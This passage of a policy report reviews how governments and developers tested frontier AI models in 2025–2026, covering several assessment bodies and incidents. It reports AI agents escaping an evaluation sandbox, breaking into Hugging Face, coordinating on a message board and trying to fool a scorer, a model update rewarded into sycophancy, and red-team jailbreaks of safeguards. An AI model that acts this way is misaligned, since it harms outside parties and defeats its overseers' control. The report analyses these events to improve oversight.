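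Chris Fall replaced him and left in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In a letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned, and in another cited reports that the White House had ousted him (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

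The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the change on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Some expect the change to bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

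Either outcome is possible, and outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened because the centre now publishes less. In June, the White House told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to press reports summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements and no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

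The halt was only partial. The centre finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published the results online. CAISI (2026) judged it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The centre also still writes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. Other developers can use this guidance, but neither they nor the public can learn from it what the centre found in any American model.

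A joint report with Britain shows that such publication can come before a model's weights are due to be released. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On average it got to step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which was the most serious result possible. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

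The report is a good example of a quick assessment, and the institutes were candid about its limits. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the simulated network had no active defenders. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Still, companies had a useful warning before anyone could download the model. Neither institute had the power to make Moonshot add safeguards or delay the release.

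### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave intelligence and security agencies a larger part in testing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has the following steps:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
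2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that level.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

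The order gave the agencies 60 days to set this up. It also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The order is therefore meant to give defenders a head start as well as to have the model tested. News reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

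An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days should be enough for a careful cyber assessment if testers get a working model on the first day, but it leaves little time to fix a serious flaw and test the fix. Ninety days would have been enough for both, but it would also have given companies a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, since a rival could launch two models in that time.

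The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme's main benefit as earlier detection of weaknesses and possible misuse. It adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. Collecting details of many unreleased models in federal systems also gives attackers a reason to target those systems.

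Some supporters of closer government review want it to start earlier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that companies should have to disclose any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development. This would also cover internal deployment.

Other critics accept the aim but object that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, and recommends federally funded research centres as a check. The concern is well founded, since only a comparison with other teams exposed Singapore's faulty mathematics score in the first joint exercise.

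Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense because a published set of attack tasks could help criminals, and developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. But the joint report on Kimi K3 included scores, methods and limitations without revealing a working attack. The NSA could publish similar summaries, or let a second team with security clearance repeat a sample of its tests.

A larger problem is that the order's tests cover only cyber capability. A model that is unusually good at helping with a biological weapon but ordinary at hacking would not meet the threshold. CAISI tests for this biological risk under its own agreements, but it has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

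### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened before the framework was in place. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called this the first known case of its kind. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

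Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman had also discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House had been able to preview its abilities. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public.

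The episode shows that the American government can delay a release without a licensing law. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government remove a competitor's best models from sale, so it may well have treated the request as an order.

Informal power of this kind works quickly, which is valuable when testers find something alarming, but it has weaknesses as a way to assess models. Before the request, OpenAI had no published threshold for what would trigger one. The government also doesn't appear to have published what its testers found or what changed during those two weeks, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay prevented harm. Another administration, or the same one a month later, could treat a similar model quite differently.

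### The framework since August

A White House official said the framework for testing AI models was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, 4 August, staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

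Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

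Testing a nearly final version makes the results more relevant to what customers will get. The limits on employees are a sensible protection against theft and misuse inside the company, but these limits come late because a developer may already have used the model widely by the time it is nearly finished.

Excluding open models leaves a much larger gap, since testing before release matters most for them. The framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with Washington (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). That explains the gap for Chinese developers, but American companies also release open models and could be asked to submit them for testing first.

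Officials have said little about how the reviews are going. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part. Officials could publish the number of models reviewed, the median review time and the number of changes requested without revealing secrets, and these figures would at least show whether the scheme is working.

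Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute added that the public can't examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. The objection to secrecy is stronger for a voluntary scheme than for a compulsory one, because outsiders can't tell who has opted out.

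Companies are taking on more of the checking. Under the White House accord, six of them agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would then have. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and don't depend on developers for business. But they are useful only if they can report unwelcome results to someone who will act on them.

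### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI has put its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, nearly four times METR's 27. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Many of its staff do research instead of testing releases, but it has enough people to cover several harm areas at once while also developing new tests.

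UK AISI is also the most open of the government testers. It has published the rates at which leading models cheat, the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, and signs that models identify tasks as likely tests. It also tests models from developers that never invited it to. For example, it compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones on short hacking tasks and long attacks on simulated networks. It repeats such tests over time, so readers can see how far open models lag behind closed ones, and therefore how long defenders have before an ability becomes available to everyone.

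AISI's weakness is that nearly all the leading developers are American and give it access voluntarily. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

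The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That order is understandable if a model can break into government networks, but it also means AISI may get a model later, with fewer days left before launch.

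Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month.

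The break was temporary, and AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But the case shows how little Britain can do if access stops. AISI can neither require a company to submit a model nor delay a launch while it waits for one. Its funding and staff give it continuity that CAISSI lacks, but a decision in Washington can still interrupt its most important work.

### Flaws that developers fixed

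The best evidence that government testing reduces risk comes from cases where a developer changed something because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each described such cases in September 2025.

AISI had begun attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year, before the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that didn't refuse requests, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its engineering and enforcement and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

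The American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought their other defences made the flaws harmless. The centre's team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and this succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The centre had seen the product early but found these flaws in the released version. This is evidence that government testers are skilled, but also that an early look can miss serious problems.

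The two governments' testers attacked early versions of the filters Anthropic uses to protect Claude from requests about weapons. One attack added false notes saying that a human had already reviewed the content. Another disguised harmful exchanges so well that it worked as a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

The companies chose what to publish in these accounts and had reason to present the cooperation as a success. They don't say how many reports led to no change. The accounts are still quite persuasive because they name specific faults, including one in ChatGPT Agent whose danger the company's own engineers had wrongly dismissed. The testers got results without any power to stop a release. But they had deep access, time for several rounds of testing, and a developer willing to act on what they found, none of which a careless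 developer would offer voluntarily.

### The European Union's AI Office

Unlike AISI, the AI Office has legal powers over every provider of the most capable models on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. Those powers come from legislation, so a change of leadership can't easily end the programme.

The EU AI Office's capacity to test is much less certain. Its roughly 40 AI safety staff also have to read companies' frameworks and reports, answer questions and prepare enforcement. The AI Act lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it doesn't have to employ every specialist. In 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

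Four months after the office's enforcement powers began, there is no public sign that it has completed its own assessment of a new frontier model or ordered a company to change one. It is too soon to count this as a failure.

A more lasting limitation is that the Code doesn't require companies to send their reports before launch, so the office will often start reading them after customers have the model. To prevent harm before release, the office would have to use its contacts with companies during development and have enough staff to read drafts quickly.

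### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, review the filing and test the model themselves, and a company cannot fully launch until they accept the filing.

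The system has handled far more products than any Western tester. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services. This is possible partly because the company does most of the testing, following a fixed procedure. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state or socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. The model must answer at least 90% of the sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

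Other assessors could usefully copy the last rule, since it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The rest of the recipe is poorly suited to testing for catastrophic harm. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. Most of the listed risks concern what a chatbot says, and the recipe includes none of the long agent tasks that reveal hacking ability or attempts to escape control.

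The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, although agents used this way have already caused trouble at American companies. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is to pass or whether officials have privately looked for more serious dangers. Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, attempted every kind of cyberattack that the British and American testers requested.

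## Incidents where assessment was missing or failed

Developers, private assessors and governments all test models, but serious problems still get through. Four incidents in 2025 and 2026 left enough public evidence to work out, at least partly, what was tested beforehand and what went wrong.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

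OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before the release:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding and conversation.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help to malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.
- In-house experts spent time talking to the model.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI measured their reactions.

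The automated results were generally good and the users in the trial liked the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' concerns and launched the model. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The way OpenAI trained the update helps explain why the A/B test with users didn't catch the fault. The model wrote answers, a set of reward signals scored them, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the answers that scored higher. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI also believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.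 The A/B test then judged the finished model partly by the same buttons, so it couldn't distinguish winning approval from being helpful. A developer needs a measure that it didn't use in training to catch such an error.

OpenAI had tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin also said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is a company's standing instruction to its model, and a developer can rewrite it within hours. Assessors therefore have to test the whole combination that customers will get, and retest it whenever any part changes.

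The harm is hard to measure. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A user who was really ill could have received the same reply. The faulty version was in general use for about four days, and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people it hurt.

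Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update had no new model name, so a rule that covers only new models would not have applied to it.

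### Grok and the undressed images

In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and released a coding model in breach of xAI's own framework. A much more visible failure began around the end of the year on X, Elon Musk's social network, where Grok's account can generate and edit pictures. Users got it to produce images of real people undressed, and shared them. Some of the reported images sexualised children.

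The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The figures suggest the behaviour was common enough for even a small test to detect, though they don't show how many of the pictures were illegal or how many of the people had consented.

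If an image tool complies with one in ten requests to undress somebody, a tester who makes 29 such requests, using photographs of consenting adults, has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the tool complies half the time, five requests are enough. A tester can therefore find a common failure in an afternoon, although ruling out a rare one takes thousands of runs.

There seems to be no published account of what xAI tested before it gave users this feature. It may have run no relevant tests, or known about the problem and released the feature anyway.

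Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under a law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). A finding on that point would help establish whether assessment was missing in this case. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before it can reach a final one.

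X said within days that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed X's measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open, and that the British data protection regulator began its own. X announced the restriction only about three weeks after the start of the period that AI Forensics studied, so it could probably have built something similar before launch.

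The duties at issue come from laws about online platforms, not AI models. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms like X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. California's SB 53 would not have helped, because it defines catastrophic risk by mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A developer can meet every duty to assess catastrophic risk and still release a tool that harms many people individually.

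### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 underwent far more testing. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to selected organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing period, and warned that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

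An outside bug bounty, which invites people to look for flaws, contributed more than 1,000 of those hours and also found no universal jailbreak. But if finding one took 330 hours on average, 1,000 hours of testing would miss it about 5% of the time. Once the model was public, a thousand people could together put in 330 hours in 20 minutes. The bounty was therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but weak evidence that nobody would find one after release.

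Amazon then found a narrower bypass. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and the treasury secretary on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

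The two sides disagree about what happened in between. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the problem (*They screwed us*, 2026).

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday that failed to persuade the company. An Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The article also cites a source close to the company, who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

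They also disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Officials maintained that it gave access to dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later repeated the work on other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask.

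Anthropic's comparison is persuasive because it names the models, so others can test them. If a small, older model can do the same thing, the bypass added little danger. But the officials had other concerns, including Chinese access to the model, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before the launch.

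The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that the American testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre thought highly of safeguards that another part of the government had treated as a reason to pull the product.

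Anthropic had said at launch that some bypasses would be found, so its tests hadn't been misleading. But the company and the government had never agreed how serious a bypass would have to be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and to turn into a real attack. The ratings would be more convincing if someone other than the model's developer assigned them.

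Nobody has publicly linked the bypass to an actual attack. The clearest harm came from the withdrawal, which left customers, including those using the model to find and fix flaws, without it for nearly three weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

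An internal research prototype was responsible for most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

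OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it knew about |
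| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then OpenAI's agents had moved on to the company's own research systems, where they eventually gained full control of one cluster of machines.

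Very hard tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents also had an unusually large budget for reasoning, and some used it to try riskier methods instead of giving up. The UK AI Security Institute had seen similar behavior on a smaller scale when a model given an impossible task tried to get into the institute's own test systems.

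In July OpenAI said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but this explanation was incomplete. Five weeks later, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and had broken in to learn how to make the automated scorer accept those answers as honest. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to fool, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

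The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a few agents described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and declined to join. An average tendency to behave well offered little protection, because the agents that joined could share what they had found with hundreds of others.

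OpenAI had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

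OpenAI had a good reason to remove those instructions for the test, but it could have kept the monitor running, because a monitor that only observes and sends alerts doesn't reduce a model's measured ability.

The incident shows that an evaluation can cause harm. Testers remove a capable model's restraints and give it a reason to attack something. If the sandbox fails, the model can attack outsiders who may not know it exists. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and still missed the flaws that the agents found. A smaller developer running the same tests takes the same risk, probably with fewer security staff. More testing is therefore safer only if the assessor can contain and monitor the model.

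The Hugging Face breach also shows why assessment can't wait for release. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack, so a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered it. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had also got into outside systems during tests.

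OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July, so the outside investigators didn't examine why nobody acted on the signs in late May. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact instructions. Without them, outsiders can't judge how far the wording of the test encouraged the attack.

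### Selection and hindsight

These four cases can't show how often assessment fails, because they are known only through something going wrong, while a fault that testers catch before launch usually gets at most a line in a system card. The flaws that the American and British institutes found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 became public only because the companies chose to describe them.

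All four cases also involve large companies. ChatGPT has enough users for a change of tone to become news within a weekend, and Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the intruder. A small developer's faulty model may hurt people without anyone tracing the harm back to it. Tracing harm is even harder with open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers and the developer sees no logs. The lack of a well-documented case from a small developer is therefore weak evidence that small developers' models haven't caused harm.

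No one can rerun April 2025 with a sycophancy test in place, but a developer can do something close by running a new test on both the faulty version and the one before it. If the test clearly separates the two, it would at least have given a warning. OpenAI did much the same when it ran its monitors over recordings of the Hugging Face attack. Such checks can't show whether managers would have acted on the warning.

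Hindsight makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. Suppose experts feel uneasy about 20 updates, and three turn out to be harmful. Holding back all 20 for a week would delay 17 harmless updates. That delay still seems worthwhile for a change in a chatbot's tone, but nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. Developers could publish how often their testers object, what management decides, and what happens next.

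### Three kinds of failure

An assessment can be missing, fail to detect the problem, or produce a warning that somebody overrules. Most of these incidents don't fit neatly into one category.

| Incident | No assessment | Test missed the problem | Warning overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Yes: no sycophancy test, and a user trial that favoured flattery | Yes: the experts' unease |
| Grok images | Possibly; Ofcom's investigation covers this | Unknown | Unknown |
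| Claude Fable 5 | No | Only if a narrow bypass counts as a failure | Only in the government's account, and after release |
| Hugging Face | In part: no monitoring of these tests | Yes: undiscovered flaws in the sandbox | Yes: the alert of 27 June |

Improving tests doesn't help if companies don't run them. If Ofcom finds that X skipped its risk assessment, the remedy is to require one, with a penalty large enough to deter companies from skipping it. The requirement would have to cover new features and updates as well as new models, since neither Grok's image editing nor the GPT-4o update came with a new model name.

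A legal duty to test doesn't help when the tests miss the problem, because the company has already complied. Dealing with such problems requires a wider range of tests, people who look for faults the tests don't cover, and a way to undo the release. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

When someone overrules a warning, the remedy is to change who decides and how. The experts who disliked the GPT-4o update had no power to delay it, and the on-call staff who saw the alert in June let the run continue. More testing would only have given the same people more warnings to set aside. For the most severe alerts from its monitors, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

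## Lessons from other fields that require prior review

Regulators in other industries have spent decades checking products from many companies before the public relies on them. Their records include figures on staffing, delays and errors, which are mostly missing for AI.

### Medicines in the United States

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to review one, and over 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised faster reviews in return. According to a medical review article, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the median fell to 17 months within two years. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration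 new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, reports a median of 9.9 months after 2012.

The FDA promises to decide on an application by a certain date, but it may refuse approval. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met all ten of its review deadlines for applications from fiscal year 2024, and on the first attempt it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones. A company whose application is refused can fix the problem and apply again. One maker of epinephrine got its final approval in the fifth round, after more than four years.

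The FDA spends about 7,849 staff hours, or 196 person-weeks, reviewing a novel drug. That is eight times the 24 person-weeks allowed for a frontier model in the earlier illustration. At the FDA's level of effort, assessing all 110 releases in that illustration would take about 480 people instead of 59.

Reviewing original drug applications is a small part of the FDA's work. Its drug programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress*. Companies filed 157 original applications that year, and reviewing them would occupy at most about 430 people, based on the FDA's average hours per application. Other staff advise companies during development, review changes to existing drugs, inspect factories and monitor side effects. An AI budget that covered only the testing of new models would probably be far too small.

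Fees paid for about 77% of the $1.76 billion cost of the FDA's drug review programme in fiscal 2025. The FDA pools the fees and doesn't treat them as payment for a particular review. It aims to collect 80% of them from annual charges on drugs already approved, so established companies pay for most of the system. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its own contribution.

This protects a reviewer from any single applicant better than it protects the agency from the industry as a whole. Every five years, the FDA consults companies and patient groups, then sets new goals in exchange for the fees. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the faster reviews under this system to a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and industry. Deadlines may also distort decisions. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*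 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

The share of applications that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, which could mean that applications improved or that reviewers became more lenient. The record is strong evidence that money and staff can shorten a queue, but much weaker evidence that the faster reviews were as good as the slower ones.

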